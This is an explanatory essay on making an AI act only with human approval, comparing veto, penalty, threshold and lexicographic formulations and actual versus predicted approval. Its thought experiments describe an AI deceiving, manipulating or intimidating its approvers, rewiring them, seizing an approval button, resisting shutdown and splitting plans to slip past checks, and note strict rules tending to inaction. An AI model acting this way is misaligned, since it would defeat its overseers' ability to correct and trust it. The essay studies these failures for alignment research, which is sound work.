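# Making an AI act only with human approval: the utility-function condition and the difficulty of specifying approval

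## What is the proposal to make an AI act only with human approval?

One proposal for making a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safe is to build human approval into its objective. Whatever else the AI is trying to achieve, it rejects any action that people would not approve of. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want. People have proposed it several times since at least 2011, mostly in forum threads and blog posts. The rule is easy to state, but the main difficulty is specifying what counts as approval, because a person may say yes to a terrible plan after someone has lied to them, manipulated their emotions or frightened them.

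### Utility functions and what they leave out

The proposal starts from a standard theoretical model of a rational agent. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it prefers outcomes with higher numbers. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes utility as measuring "the degree of desirability of anything from pizza to paradise".

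Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent compares plans, each an action or a sequence of actions, by their expected utility. For each plan, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. It then carries out the plan with the highest total. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld proposed weighting outcomes by their probability, and in the eighteenth, Daniel Bernoulli added the notion of utility.

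Suppose a city with 30 road deaths a year asks an agent of this kind to reduce them, and the agent's utility function is the number of deaths avoided next year. Rebuilding the worst junctions has an 80% chance of avoiding 10 deaths and a 20% chance of avoiding only 5, if the work runs late. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Installing a network of speed cameras has a 50% chance of avoiding 16 deaths and a 50% chance of avoiding none, if a court strikes it down. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 8. The agent therefore rebuilds the junctions, and everyone is happy with that choice.

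Suppose the agent is clever enough to find another plan: a software update that stops every car in the city from starting. This plan has a 95% chance of avoiding all 30 deaths and a 5% chance of achieving nothing, so its expected utility is 28.5, more than three times the score of the junctions. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but its utility function covers only road deaths, so the lost jobs, the empty shops and the patients whom no ambulance reaches count for nothing. A less capable agent would have done less harm here because it would never have thought of the update.

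Real AI systems fit this description only loosely, and nobody can inspect a language model and find its utility function. But any system that searches hard for ways to score well on some measure can have the same problem. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* describes a household robot that must cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat and cooks the cat.

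Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gave the best-known version in 2007. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man in a wheelchair wants to get his elderly mother out of a burning building using an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever outcome its user specifies more likely. He specifies that she should be far from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear. Each clause he adds blocks only one route to a bad outcome, so if he rules out explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

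Yudkowsky argues that the request sounds safe only because the person making it never considers the plans they would find abhorrent. A human rescuer would overlook the same plans, but the device would consider them. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

### "Don't do anything your designer wouldn't approve of"

In March 2011, *The Friendly AI Game* invited users of LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, to post a utility function for a "Friendly AI", then a common name for an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Other players would explain how a superhuman intelligence with that utility function would do something hideous. The organiser hoped, among other things, to convince people that the problem was hard, and warned that failing to find a flaw in a proposal would not prove it safe.

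A user called Alexandros proposed what may be the plainest statement of the approval idea: "Don't do anything your designer wouldn't approve of". Alexandros called it a pet theory and invited others to refute it. It is strictly a condition rather than a utility function, because it doesn't assign numbers to outcomes, and it needs some other goal to work on, such as reducing road deaths. An approval condition is a part of an AI's objective that rules out or penalises actions people do not, or would not, approve of. The approver is the person or group whose verdict the condition refers to.

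Alexandros took the idea from a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not currently want anyone murdered. Similarly, the designer's present judgement is supposed to settle whether the AI may do something that would later change the designer's judgement. To supply that present judgement, Alexandros suggested putting an emulation of the designer inside the AI and submitting every plan to it.

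Alexandros also argued that the rule would prevent an AI from getting around it. An AI that wanted to trick its designer into approving a plan by making it very complicated would first need approval for the trick, and the designer would refuse. The designer would also reject a plan to alter them into someone who says yes to everything. Much of the proposal depends on whether this argument is correct.

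The idea came back in 2016, this time requiring humanity's approval instead of the designer's. In *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a LessWrong user named Houshalter suggested controlling an AI by making it imitate people, with another AI checking the output for anything a human was unlikely to have produced. A commenter replied that a mechanism for discarding solutions no human could have invented could also discard "actions of which humankind would not approve". The commenter thought the formal way to express this was "to add the condition to the AI's utility function".

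In the city example, the condition rules out the software update, because hardly anyone would approve of it, and the agent goes back to rebuilding junctions. Nobody had to foresee the update or decide in advance how many shops are worth one ambulance. *Value is Complex and Fragile* gives the example of a cake recipe for a mind that lacks human common sense. The recipe would have to exclude squid, gamma radiation, Toyotas and an endless list of other things. Someone who could write only a small part of that list would still reject a cake with a Toyota in it. People are much better at recognising a bad plan than at describing all bad plans beforehand, at least when they can see what is bad about it.

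The condition therefore seems to avoid Yudkowsky's conclusion. It refers to the judgement people already have, so nobody needs to condense human morality into a wish. The same short clause would also work for any task, whether the AI is managing traffic or collecting stamps.

Another argument for the proposal gets stronger as AI improves, because it relies on the AI knowing what people approve of, and a very capable AI presumably would. Houshalter granted this in the 2016 exchange but wrote, "The hard part is making it care what humans think." In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024, Yudkowsky also denied ever claiming that a superintelligence would be unable to predict human values. The essay is about how much the AI's goal has to contain. An approval condition would make the AI's choices depend directly on its knowledge of people. This would make the designers' job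 easier only if they can specify the single notion of approval more reliably than everything people value, and even then they have to specify it in terms the machine can use.

### A veto, a goal and a click

Discussions of the proposal often fail to distinguish between a condition that vetoes plans, a goal of being approved of, and a person clicking "approve" on each step. These can lead to quite different behaviour, even when the agent has the same plans to choose from. Suppose the city's agent has also thought of a publicity campaign about how safe the roads are, which would save nobody but would please residents.

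| Plan | Expected deaths avoided | Residents who would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild junctions | 9 | 70% |
| Install speed cameras | 8 | 40% |
| Stop every car from starting | 28.5 | 1% |
| Run a publicity campaign | 0 | 90% |

With a veto, the agent keeps its original goal but chooses only among plans that pass. If a plan needs approval from a majority of residents, both the junctions and the campaign pass. The agent then rebuilds the junctions because that plan scores 9 and the campaign scores 0. The campaign's greater popularity doesn't affect the choice. If no plan had passed, the agent would have taken its null action, which usually means doing nothing. Designers can build a veto as an outright ban, as a penalty subtracted from a disapproved plan's utility, or as a lexicographic priority, a ranking in which no number of lives saved makes up for disapproval.

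If approval is the goal, the agent runs the publicity campaign, because road deaths now matter to it only so far as they affect the ratings. The most careful version of this idea is the approval-directed agent, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *Approval directed agents*. It estimates how an overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An overseer who considered the publicity campaign at length might well rate it poorly, but the agent still has no separate goal for approval to restrain.

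Step-by-step sign-off requires a person to approve each action the AI proposes, but doesn't change the AI's objective. For example, a coding assistant might wait for its user to click "approve" before running each command. In the city, the agent would still rank stopping the cars highest and propose it, and the cars would keep running only because an official refused. Sign-off also takes someone's time at every step, whereas a condition about what people would approve of can use a prediction without anyone being present.

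Real designs can combine human sign-off on a sample of actions with approval as the AI's goal. *In defense of maximization* describes a hypothetical system in which a human operator reviews a small fraction of the AI's actions before it takes them, and the AI chooses every action to maximize the approval it would get if reviewed. The essay acknowledges that approval is only a proxy here for what people care about, which is whether the actions lead to good consequences.

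It is easy to mistake a goal for a precondition. In *Would this be a solution to the problem of literal-Genie omniscient AIs?*, Wheatley (2017) imagined an all-knowing AI ordered to collect as many stamps as possible, and proposed to control it with a "precondition" that says "Your reward function is measured in terms of how well the person" who gave the order would have reacted if they had heard the AI's plan when they gave it. A precondition would have left the AI collecting stamps within limits, but this wording makes the person's reaction the AI's goal instead of the stamps.

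Something similar happened in the 2016 exchange. The commenter had suggested discarding actions that humankind would reject. Houshalter replied that a robot built to maximise the probability of a human pressing an "approve" button could steal the button and press it forever. This objection is hard to answer if approval is the AI's goal. Applying it to a veto takes a further argument, because the AI then gains from a button press only if it lets through a plan that scores well on something else.

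### What makes a yes worth having

Whether the proposal can work depends on two questions. The first is how to write the condition, which must specify what the AI has to submit as a plan, how disapproval changes a plan's score, and what happens when no plan is approved. The second is what counts as approval, and from whom. Approval could mean the verdict people actually give when asked, the verdict an AI predicts they would give, or the verdict they would reach if they were well informed and had thought about it for a long time.

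A detail in Yudkowsky's story shows that a good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to the other. The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and the device treats any future in which the user presses it as enormously bad. After the explosion, the man reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on him before he can press it. The rule was precise and the device satisfied it, but the designers had specified only the absence of a recorded complaint, which is a poor substitute for approval.

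A recorded yes can also fall short of real approval. Houshalter doubted the approval idea because people "can be tricked, manipulated, hacked, intimidated", and the city's agent could get its software update past the council in any of these ways. It could deceive the councillors by describing the update as a routine safety patch and omitting that no car would start afterwards. It could manipulate them, for instance by sending a councillor who has lost a child in a crash a stream of messages timed and worded to stop her weighing the plan at all. Philosophers disagree about exactly where manipulation begins, but it involves influencing someone in a way that bypasses or weakens their reasoning, and "hacking" a person looks like an extreme case of it. Or the agent could intimidate the councillors by hinting that the hospital might lose power if they refused.

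In each case, the minutes of the meeting would show a vote in favour, but the agent would have obtained false approval, meaning approval of a plan that the approver would reject if informed, clear-headed and free from pressure. False approval would satisfy a condition that requires only a vote in favour.

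## How can an approval condition be written into an AI's objective?

Even when nobody has deceived or frightened the approver, and every yes and no is sincere, the choice between a ban, a penalty and a lexicographic priority matters. The agent usually still has to estimate how likely the approver is to object to each plan.

Suppose an agent has three plans. The utilities are expected utilities under its original goal, before approval comes into it.

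| Plan | Utility | Chance of disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30% |
| B | 60 | 1% |
| C (null action) | 0 | 0% |

Without a condition, the agent carries out plan A.

### Four formulas

Write U(a) for the utility of a plan a, and p(a) for the probability that the approver disapproves of it. The most literal version of the condition is a filter on the set of allowed plans:

maximise U(a) among the plans that the approver does not disapprove of

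If no plan qualifies, the agent takes the null action. This works very well when the agent can ask before it acts. It asks about A first and gets a yes 70% of the time. If the answer is no, it asks about B. Assuming the two answers are independent, its expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.99 × 60 = 87.8. It never carries out a plan the approver has rejected.

The filter requires a yes or no for each plan, but an agent that can't ask the approver has only the probability of approval. If the agent counts a plan as approved only when approval is certain, C is the only plan left. If it counts a plan as approved when approval is more likely than rejection, A passes, and the agent runs a 30% risk of doing something the approver rejects.

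A finite penalty uses the probabilities directly:

maximise U(a) − λ × p(a)

Here λ (lambda) is the number of points a plan loses if the approver disapproves of it, and multiplying by p(a) gives the expected loss. With λ = 100, plan A scores 70, B scores 59 and C scores 0, so the agent still picks A. With λ = 1,000, the scores are −200, 50 and 0, and it picks B. With λ = 10,000, they are −2,900, −40 and 0, and it picks C, which is to do nothing. B overtakes A once λ passes 40 ÷ 0.29, or about 138, because 60 − 0.01λ is then greater than 100 − 0.3λ. C overtakes B once λ passes 60 ÷ 0.01 = 6,000.

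Under lexicographic priority, the agent compares the chances of disapproval first and looks at utility only to break a tie:

minimise p(a), then maximise U(a) among the plans that tie

C wins because 0% is less than 1%. Raising B's utility from 60 to 60 million would make no difference.

The fourth form sets a threshold t on the probability of disapproval:

maximise U(a) among the plans with p(a) ≤ t

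With a threshold of 5%, A drops out, and B beats C by 60 to 0.

| Form | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| Filter, if the agent can ask | A if the answer is yes, otherwise usually B |
| Filter, if approval must be certain | C |
| Penalty below about 138 | A |
| Penalty between about 138 and 6,000 | B |
| Penalty above 6,000 | C |
| Lexicographic priority | C |
| Threshold of 5% | B |

So "the AI needs our approval" is compatible with all three plans. The formulas also simplify disapproval to a yes or no. Perhaps the people who dislike plan A would object only mildly, while the few who might reject plan B would be horrified. A designer could make the penalty depend on how strongly people object, but would then need a way to measure that.

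### Setting the size of a penalty

A penalty of 1,000 and a threshold of 5% both lead to plan B. Engineers who train neural networks often treat penalties and thresholds as interchangeable, and add a requirement, such as a limit on unsafe answers, to the training objective as a penalty with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is often the wrong choice when the requirement is non-negotiable.

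One of their reasons is that there may be no weight that gives the right answer. Suppose the agent thinks of another plan, worth 63 with a 4% chance of disapproval. Under the 5% threshold, the agent switches to it from B, because 63 is more than 60. But no penalty weight λ makes the agent choose it, because it beats B only if λ is below 100 and beats A only if λ is above 142. As λ rises, the agent switches directly from A to B. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in a smooth problem with a continuous range of options, where every fixed weight pushes the solution to one end of the range or the other. One end breaks the limit, and the other stays further below it than required, which reduces performance.

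The effect of a given weight is also hard to predict. A city council could sensibly debate whether a 5% chance of disapproval is too high, but it could hardly debate whether λ should be 1,000, because the effect of that number depends on the units of utility and on which plans are available. Engineers usually find a workable weight by trial and error. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding an acceptable weight took seven training runs.

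The third reason is accountability. Raising a threshold from 5% to 10% visibly relaxes the rule, but lowering λ can pass for routine tuning. A language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, even though nobody proposed that trade.

They suggest stating the limit and using a training method that aims at it. In their example, the weight rises while the model breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. They acknowledge that a model can meet a limit on its training data and still break it on new data. This is a serious problem for an approval condition, which people want mainly for plans that nobody has thought of yet.

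### Putting approval above everything else

Making the penalty enormous instead of working out its exact size can go wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how in the closely related problem of making a robot shut down when a person tells it to.

In one model, the robot's utility is the value of its work plus a bonus for following the person's instruction to shut down or stay on. For a single task, the bonus only has to be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. But if the robot has many tasks, the gains add up. With a bonus of 1,000 points and a gain of 60 points per task, the robot does better by disobeying once it has seventeen tasks. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks, which has no upper limit. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity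 plus 60 equals infinity plus 5, so an obedient robot would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that lexicographic priority solves this problem. The robot's utility becomes a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the robot follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of its work. The robot compares options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. It therefore obeys however many tasks are at stake and still does its work well. Such a scale is called non-Archimedean, which here means that some losses outweigh any finite gain.

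The proof also requires the first number to depend on what the person has said. A robot with a fixed preference for being on will resist shutdown, and one with a fixed preference for being off will try to cause it. A robot that learns from examples of human choices can easily learn one of these fixed preferences, for instance if the records leave out the person's instructions. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the top layer in by hand and letting the robot learn only the value of the work. They leave open how to implement such a utility in a real system.

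This result carries over to an approval condition when the agent already has the approver's answer. A shutdown instruction is short and clear, and the robot knows whether it has received one. But an agent that has to predict the approver's answer will almost never assign disapproval a probability of exactly zero. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with "do not kill" as a top-priority rule. Every car journey carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that applies the rule literally may refuse to drive to get coffee.

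Philosophers have raised the same problem for any moral theory in which some duties have absolute priority. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways of applying such a duty when it is uncertain whether an act would violate it. If any chance of a violation rules an act out, almost everything is forbidden. If an act is ruled out only when it is certain to violate the duty, the duty almost never applies, since hardly anything is certain. Ruling out acts only when the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold avoids both results, but it can permit each of two acts while forbidding doing both.

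For the approval condition, the first of these is the strict priority that picks plan C. Under uncertainty, strict priority tends towards inaction. It would reject a cure for cancer that had a one-in-a-billion chance of disapproval if the alternative were to do nothing and nobody could object to inaction.

A lexicographic ranking still has an advantage over an infinite penalty. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, with a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of a fatal reaction respectively. If a death counts as infinitely bad, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor has no reason to prefer any of them. A lexicographic ranking correctly puts the safest drug first. It gives the wrong answer only when the choice is between avoiding a tiny risk and gaining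 a lesser good.

Inaction also scores highest only if people are sure to accept it. If there is a 2% chance that the approver would object to the agent doing nothing, plan B, with a 1% chance of disapproval, beats plan C. But a plan to print a cheerful leaflet, worth 1 point and with a 0.1% chance of disapproval, would beat them both. The agent therefore looks for the action least likely to be disapproved of, and its original goal hardly matters.

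A designer who wants approval to come first will probably need to set a threshold for it and use the original goal to choose among the plans that pass. Anthropic makes a similar compromise in the published guidance for its Claude models. The guidance lists seven things Claude should never do, such as giving serious help to people trying to build biological weapons, and describes these rules as "filters on the space of acceptable actions". They apply mainly when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that an action would break one. In less clear cases, Claude is supposed to weigh the considerations as usual.

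These prohibitions are mostly about particular harms, but the guidance also includes something very close to an approval condition: Claude should avoid actions that the people it answers to have prohibited or "would prohibit if asked". Anthropic gives this a high priority but doesn't make it one of the seven absolute rules. A language model learns such guidance through training, not as a formula, and the threshold depends on how the model interprets "quite likely".

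### Rules that a program can check

Strict rules can be written as code. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, built a small program that chooses between actions by checking them against a list of ethical rules. Each rule is a test that returns "yes" if an action violates it, and each has a priority. To compare two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which their number of violations differs and selects the action with fewer violations at that priority.

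In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, and lying would violate truthfulness. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50, so the program lies, although nobody wrote an exception for attackers.

A designer can also mark a rule as hard. An action that breaks a hard rule is inadmissible if some alternative breaks no hard rule. If every available action breaks a hard rule, the program reports this. It also reports when two actions tie under the rules, so that a person or some other objective can break the tie.

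An approval condition would fit into this program as one more hard rule, which an action violates if the approver disapproves of it. But the test can only return yes or no, so someone has to decide beforehand whether a 30% or a 1% chance of disapproval counts as a violation. With a 5% threshold, plan A is inadmissible, while B and C pass. The program has no utility function to rank B and C, so it would report a tie, which the agent's original goal would have to break. This is the threshold form again, with the threshold built into the test.

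Drechsler and Plump also sketch a rule about the order of events, in the style of a language engineers use to check computer chips. Whenever the agent takes a dangerous action, a variable called "authorized" must be true, and a separate component sets it to true only after a person has given valid authorisation. This is a neat way to write step-by-step sign-off, but the program they built doesn't include it.

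They acknowledge limits on what such a system could guarantee. The program receives "manipulates a person: yes or no" as an input instead of determining it from the conversation. If that input is wrong, the program will reach a bad decision even though its reasoning is correct. They also consider it unrealistic to verify the inner workings of a large language model with current techniques. Formal checks are more promising where the AI's behaviour is already explicit, such as when it calls a tool or writes to memory.

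### When no plan passes

Plan C has been very convenient so far. It is worth 0, and nobody objects to it. Real null actions can be much worse.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. That evidently made sense when only a few lights were out. This time the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, the requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

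Waymo says that the outage itself was the main cause of the gridlock. Even so, the case shows that waiting for permission can do harm, and that a null action that is fine for one car can be bad for a fleet. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so they could be more decisive at dark signals. During the outage, it also told them to pull over and park, which is still a null action but a better one than stopping where they are.

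The formulas handle a bad null action differently. Suppose C now means stopping in the middle of a junction, and its utility is −500. With a penalty, the agent prefers C to B only when λ is above 56,000, compared with 6,000 before. With a 5% threshold, it still picks B. Under lexicographic priority, it still picks C as long as the approver is certain not to object, because utility is only a tie-breaker. These results assume that the agent's utility function counts the harm of stopping there. A function that counts only road deaths may not assign a lower utility to blocking an ambulance.

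The null action needs to be designed as carefully as the approval condition. A delivery robot's null action might be to move out of the way and wait, while software that controls a power station might keep the current settings and call an operator. Benavoli and colleagues point out that we can switch off an aeroplane's autopilot because a qualified pilot can take over. If no such person is available, the surrounding system must be able to reach a safe state without one.

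Anthropic notes that Claude can always refuse without breaking its absolute rules, but warns that refusing too often has serious costs. It would also prefer Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. An agent that checks for approval only at each next step could easily reach a point where stopping would do harm but it has no approved way to continue.

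A designer also has to decide whether the null action must pass the condition. Exempting it means the agent always has a permitted action, but that action might be terrible. Without the exemption, every option may fail in some situations. The program in *Formal Raising* would report such a situation, but its comparison routine would still rank the remaining actions by their lower-priority violations. The designer would have to decide whether the agent should then take the least bad option or wait for a person to read the report.

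### What counts as one plan

All four formulas assign a chance of disapproval to "a plan", but none of them defines where one plan ends and the next begins. A reader of Alexandros's proposal in 2011 described an AI that proposes ten thousand tiny changes to the world. Each is innocuous, but some combination of them adds up to a catastrophe. An approver who judges the changes one at a time would approve them all.

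Part of the problem is that small risks of disapproval add up. Suppose an AI may make a change only if the chance that the approver would reject it is below 5%. Ten thousand changes that each have an independent 0.01% chance of rejection would all pass, but the chance that the approver would reject at least one is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Even two plans with independent 4% chances of rejection would pass separately but together have a 7.8% chance of including something the approver would reject. Huemer raises this objection to thresholds and illustrates it with criminal trials, where a court may be confident enough to convict each defendant even though the system is virtually certain to punish some innocent people.

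A designer can deal with the arithmetic by giving the agent a budget for total change. With a budget of 5%, the agent could make 500 of these changes before it had to stop, because 500 × 0.01% = 5%. But the approver might be happy with each of the ten thousand changes and still be appalled by their combined effect. A budget doesn't prevent this, so someone has to judge the changes together. In the formal setting, Drechsler and Plump propose checking rules against whole sequences of actions for a similar reason, since many requirements concern what happens over time.

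Judging everything together brings back the problem of size, because nobody can understand a list of ten thousand changes. The reader who raised the objection pointed out that the AI would have to reduce the list to its essentials, and argued that an AI able to tell which details matter morally wouldn't need oversight.

Another participant disagreed, using the example of a waitress who tells a customer that the ice cream contains crushed peanuts. She doesn't know whether he is allergic, but she knows that some people care about peanuts, so she mentions them and lets him decide. This seems right to me for a waitress, who has only one or two things to mention. But an AI that flags everything somebody might care about could produce a summary nearly as long as the list, and the catastrophic combination might not appear in it as an item.

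Dividing plans more finely doesn't help, because whether a plan passes a threshold can depend on how it is divided. Smith shows this problem for the idea that a decision-maker may ignore very small risks. Suppose a friend gets a pill from a huge pile of painkillers, ten of which are poisoned. Treated as a single outcome, getting a poisoned pill may be too likely to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each risk may be small enough to ignore, although the friend is in the same danger. Smith proposes defining a negligible risk by how abnormal the outcome would be, instead of how improbable it is. A designer of an approval condition could more simply fix the units in advance, so that the agent cannot divide a doubtful plan into parts that pass.

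Another suggestion from the 2011 discussion was that people should approve the rules an AI uses to make its plans and leave the details to the AI. A city might approve the rule "rebuild any junction with more than two deaths a year, for up to €1 million each" and never look at individual junctions. This saves the approver a lot of reading, but it requires them to foresee what the rule will permit, which the approval condition was supposed to make unnecessary.

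### Does asking for approval need approval?

Taken literally, the condition covers everything the AI does, including asking for approval. The AI would therefore need approval to ask, and approval to ask for that approval, and so on, so it could never ask its first question. Readers raised this objection to Alexandros's proposal too, and warned that if the designer allows exceptions to avoid the problem, the AI may use one to alter the designer.

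The reply was to make asking for approval the only pre-approved action, which stops the regress. The rule in *Formal Raising* avoids the regress differently, since it requires authorisation only for dangerous actions, and presumably nobody would classify a request as dangerous.

Both solutions depend on what counts as asking. If any message to the approver counts, the AI could flatter or threaten the approver, or send a 900-page document late at night, without needing approval first. A narrower definition might allow the AI only to fill in a standard form with the proposed action, its expected effects and the main risks, and to send it through a single channel. The designer would also need to limit the number of forms, because many individually harmless requests can together overwhelm the people who answer them, as happened in San Francisco.

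Another reader asked whether the approver would have to approve each step of the computation that produces a plan. If so, the AI couldn't work out what to propose. If thinking is exempt, the condition applies only when a plan leaves the AI's planning process and reaches the world, and the designer has to make sure the planning process can't affect the world in any other way. Someone else in the discussion called "plan of action" the weak point, since the AI has to recognise that it has a plan before it can submit one. That is fairly easy for a program that lists options and then selects one, but harder for a system that acts continuously, such as a car in traffic, where the designer has to choose which of its thousands of small adjustments count as decisions.

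## Should the condition refer to actual, predicted or considered approval?

Once the agent has a plan to submit, the condition requires a verdict on it. Suppose the approver is a city's mayor, and the agent proposes replacing a set of traffic lights with a roundabout. The mayor finds roundabouts confusing, so she says no when the agent asks her. The agent's model of her, learned from her many votes for safer roads, predicted that she would say yes. If she spent a month studying the accident records and drove round a few roundabouts, she would change her mind.

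Actual approval depends on the mayor's answer today, predicted approval on the model's guess, and considered approval on the answer she would give after her month of study. "Act only with the mayor's approval" could refer to any of the three. It forbids the roundabout if it means actual approval and permits it if it means either of the others.

### Actual approval

Actual approval is an event, so people can record it and check it later. The person whose approval is required can also object to something that no model had learned she cared about. But she has to be awake and have time to answer, and the agent can influence her answer.

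In the earlier example, plan A is worth 100 points with a 30% chance of disapproval, and plan B is worth 60 with a 1% chance. Suppose the agent also has a plan D, which is to alter the approver so that she never objects to anything and then carry out plan A. If altering her reduces the value by 10 points, D is worth 90. If the condition refers to the verdict she gives afterwards, D has no chance of disapproval. With a penalty of 1,000 for disapproval, D scores 90 and B scores 50. D also passes the 5% threshold, and it wins under lexicographic priority because it ties with doing nothing on disapproval and has higher utility. An agent that left her unaltered and asked about A, then about B if she refused, could expect 87.8 points, which is still less than D's 90.

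The worry that an AI might manipulate people is older than the approval condition. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) cites a 2005 warning by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter that an AI rewarded by people might manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. In 2001, Hibbard had proposed that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

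### Wouldn't the AI have to ask first?

The best-known dispute about plan D grew out of an argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depended on a neural network that recognised smiling faces. The network might also respond to tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces, and a powerful AI would then fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard replied that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

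Yudkowsky thought that being able to tell the difference wouldn't help, because nobody inside the machine reads the code and corrects its mistakes. His essay *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) repeats a tutor's story about a student whose program printed a total before calculating it. The student thought the computer should put the instructions in the right order.

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky agreed that making an AI check its code against its programmers' intentions was an extremely good idea. But he warned that if the AI's goal is to "maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code", the best way to achieve it may be to rewire the programmers' brains.

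In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore pointed out a gap in this story. The AI checks its smiley-face plan with the programmers, and they reject it. So, he asked, "why did it decide to rewire their brains before asking them"? He thought Yudkowsky had implicitly put efficiency above everything else, so that the AI could ignore the check whenever that was quicker, although a designer could easily rank efficiency lower.

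They were describing different machines. If the AI maximises its programmers' satisfaction, rewiring them is the plan with the highest score and doesn't override any instruction. Loosemore's point about efficiency misses this. But he is right if every plan is subject to a veto. The agent then has to submit the first half of plan D, altering the approver, before she has been altered. If there is a 99.9% chance that she would refuse, D scores −909 with a penalty of 1,000. Alexandros had relied on the same argument in 2011.

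This reply works only if every act that influences the approver goes through the check and she judges each act as she is before it influences her. A rule that counts her approval after the brain surgery gives no protection.

In the discussion below his essay, Loosemore explained how he would build the check. The AI first checks whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them. If it involves force, the AI surveys a sample of people, although it can probably predict the result. At any hint of an objection, it asks everyone, and a single objection vetoes the plan. If even the experts can't understand the plan, people can refuse it for that reason alone.

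Letting people refuse what they can't understand is a good rule, but it only helps if they realise they don't understand. A critic in the same discussion replied that finding a way to explain plans so that people approve only the non-terrible ones is "most of the problem". People are easy to manipulate, so an AI that searches for plans people will say they understand may find manipulative ones.

In that case, the agent can influence the mayor through the request itself. Suppose it drafts 1,000 accurate descriptions of plan A and sends her the one most likely to get a yes. It never submits a plan to manipulate her, because it has no such plan and has only selected a message. The drafting is part of the agent's planning, which doesn't need approval, even though Alexandros was surely right that no designer would approve of a trick.

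An approved act can also influence the people who approve it. Another reader of the essay imagined an AI that gets permission to make nanomachines by telling its programmers that the machines will increase happiness, and then uses them to control the programmers. Loosemore could fairly reply that taking control is a new act and needs its own approval. That reply is harder to make when the influence requires no further decision. If the mayor approves a daily traffic briefing from the agent, a year of briefings may change which roads she finds acceptable, even though no single briefing looks like a plan to change her.

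The critic also doubted that an AI's concept of force would match ours in unusual cases. Loosemore expected the concepts to match if the AI's mind consisted of a huge number of weak, overlapping associations. Such a mind would connect the deliberate deception in manipulation with harm, so it would count manipulation as force without anyone writing a rule about it. Today's language models are much closer to this design than to the rigid logical systems he was attacking, and they usually recognise manipulation. But the critic pointed out that many weak associations prevent mistakes only if they don't all go wrong together. Training that rewards an AI for pleasing people could distort many of them at once.

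### Predicted approval

If the condition refers to predicted approval, the designer can choose the time at which the person's approval counts. Wheatley's rule for the stamp-collecting AI uses the reaction the person would have had when giving the instruction, so the AI gains nothing by altering that person later. Predicting approval also lets the agent check thousands of plans that the mayor would never have time to read.

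How well predicted approval works depends on the quality of the model. Wheatley suggested that an AI could learn what people approve of by making up stories, telling them to people and asking which endings they consider happy or sad. That could teach it a lot about familiar situations, but much less about plans that nobody has imagined. When the model wrongly predicts approval, nobody objects at the time, because the agent hasn't asked anyone.

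Even a perfect model of a person can only predict their response to a particular description of the plan. For example, the software update that stops every car from starting could be described to the mayor as "an update that will prevent nearly all road deaths", and a perfect model of the mayor may well predict a yes. If the description also mentions that ambulances won't start, the same model predicts a no. Both predictions are correct, so the condition has to specify what the person is told.

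A designer could require the description to include every fact that would change the verdict. To find those facts, the agent would run the model with and without each candidate fact and compare the answers. But some facts matter only in combination. The mayor might approve of a road closure and a hospital's move to a new site separately, but not together if the closed road is the only way to reach the new site. Twenty facts have more than a million possible combinations, so the agent would need shortcuts, and whoever designs them would decide which important facts the description might leave out.

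### The designer inside the machine

Alexandros's emulated designer, a working copy of the designer's mind in software, is the most ambitious form of predicted approval. Its answers should match the designer's even when the plan is very strange. Nobody can make such a copy yet, and Loosemore's critic expected general AI to arrive first, in which case the AI would have to predict people without fully simulating them.

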